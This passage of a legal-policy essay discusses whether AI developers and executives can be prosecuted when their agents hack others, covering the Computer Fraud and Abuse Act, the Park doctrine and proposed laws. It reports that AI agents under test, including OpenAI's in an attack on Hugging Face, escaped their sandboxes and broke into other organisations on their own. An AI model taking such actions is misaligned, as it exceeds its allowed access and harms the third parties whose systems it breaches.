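The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the Senate hearing on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the attack would make them read like an indictment with a confession in it (Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

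The comparison leaves out the main legal problem: prosecutors have to show that a defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. According to the public record, OpenAI's staff did not link their agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after it ended. Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under current law.

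Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks this defence no longer works. Only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do, and several companies have now had one. He is right that companies can no longer credibly claim ignorance. But a company that knows agents sometimes escape and carries on without proper safeguards is reckless, and a court would have to stretch the hacking law to cover recklessness because the law requires intentional access.

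Former prosecutors quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) disagree about how easily the Justice Department could prosecute a developer for its agents' hacking. Michael Zweiback, who led a cybercrime unit in Los Angeles, said the department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and might want to make an example of one. Kiran Raj, a former senior department official, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company. The FBI had announced no investigation by late September. Its director, Kash Patel, told senators the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". None of the known break-ins by developers' own models in 2026 would meet that test.

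Florida has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the 2025 Florida State University shooting. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says ChatGPT advised the gunman on weapons and on when to go to campus. FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* reports that investigators are examining what executives knew about the chatbot's behaviour and why the company designed it as it did. Uthmeier also wants a new law that would let courts fine a convicted company, appoint a monitor or suspend its business. His proposal suggests he does not expect existing law to be enough.

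### Proposals for new crimes

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced in the autumn of 2026, would fill much of the gap. It covers both criminal and civil liability (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). OpenAI could hardly deny such knowledge about agents it was testing for hacking ability, so a trial would focus on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

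Murphy said the bill would make the heads of AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". The test MeriTalk describes is close to negligence, which is stricter than current hacking law but more lenient than the Park doctrine, because a chief executive would not be guilty just for having had the power to prevent an attack.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*. Developers could be punished for building the technology even if they took precautions.

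In California civil cases, AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, as Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains. No equivalent rule applies in criminal cases, where prosecutors still have to prove whatever state of mind the offence requires.

### Should AI executives face strict liability?

Supporters of strict liability would apply the Park doctrine to AI, so that prosecutors need not prove what a chief executive knew. They can cite the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI staff saw warnings in May and June but outsiders cannot tell whether Altman heard of them. If prosecutors had to prove knowledge, executives would be safer not asking about such warnings. Frankfurter's reasoning also applies well to AI, because the owner of a hacked server has even less chance to inspect the AI system than a drug buyer has to inspect the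 drug.

The economist Dean Baker compares AI executives with drunk drivers in Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them*. A drunk driver commits a crime even without intending to crash. Tsetis (2026) asks for less in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, calling for personal consequences for executives who knowingly put the public at risk.

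The main problem is that nobody has agreed what an AI developer must do. Food companies know that they must keep rats out of their warehouses and how to do it, but no one can guarantee that a frontier model will stay in its sandbox. After an accident, a jury might convict any chief executive, or might accept that all of them were powerless to prevent it. The remedy is to base criminal liability on duties that a company can plainly carry out, such as monitoring every run in which a model can use tools, or stopping a run after a confirmed break-in. OpenAI's later decision to pay for wider monitoring suggests that the monitoring duty was possible to meet, if expensive.

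Critics also fear that engineers will stop writing warnings down, because Parnell's emails helped to convict him. But this is mainly a problem with crimes that require proof of knowledge. Under the Park doctrine, ignorance doesn't protect an executive, who may need records to show that prevention was impossible. Incident reports are a harder case, because filing one might amount to confessing to a crime. Aviation partly addresses this by usually sparing pilots a fine or suspension if they report an accidental violation to a NASA-run system within ten days. An AI law could similarly bar prosecutors from basing a strict-liability charge on a prompt and honest report.

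Another worry is that careful people will refuse the job. Marler asks in the title of his article why anyone would risk being the chief executive of a food company. Plenty of people still do, but prosecutions are too rare for this to prove much. The executives most afraid of prison may also be those most afraid of accidents, so replacing them with less cautious people would be harmful. The British reasonable-steps test would reduce that risk, but it would also make the offence less strict.

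RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) argues that heavy liability would slow American developers in their race with China, and compares such liability to blaming a carmaker for a getaway car. The comparison fits cases where a criminal misuses a model, but not the Hugging Face attack, which a model carried out on its own while its developer was testing it.

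Selective prosecution is a more serious danger than critics usually acknowledge. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed that their models broke into other organisations. If each break-in were a crime regardless of intent, a prosecutor could charge almost any leading developer and might pick one that had annoyed the president. Baker himself expects that the present Justice Department would bring such a case only to extract a payoff for dropping it. Congress could require a technical agency to investigate and refer a case before prosecutors could bring it, and state prosecutors could act when federal ones would not. Neither safeguard would remove the risk, which is a good reason to keep penalties for strict-liability offences low and reserve long sentences for executives who knew of a serious danger and ignored it.
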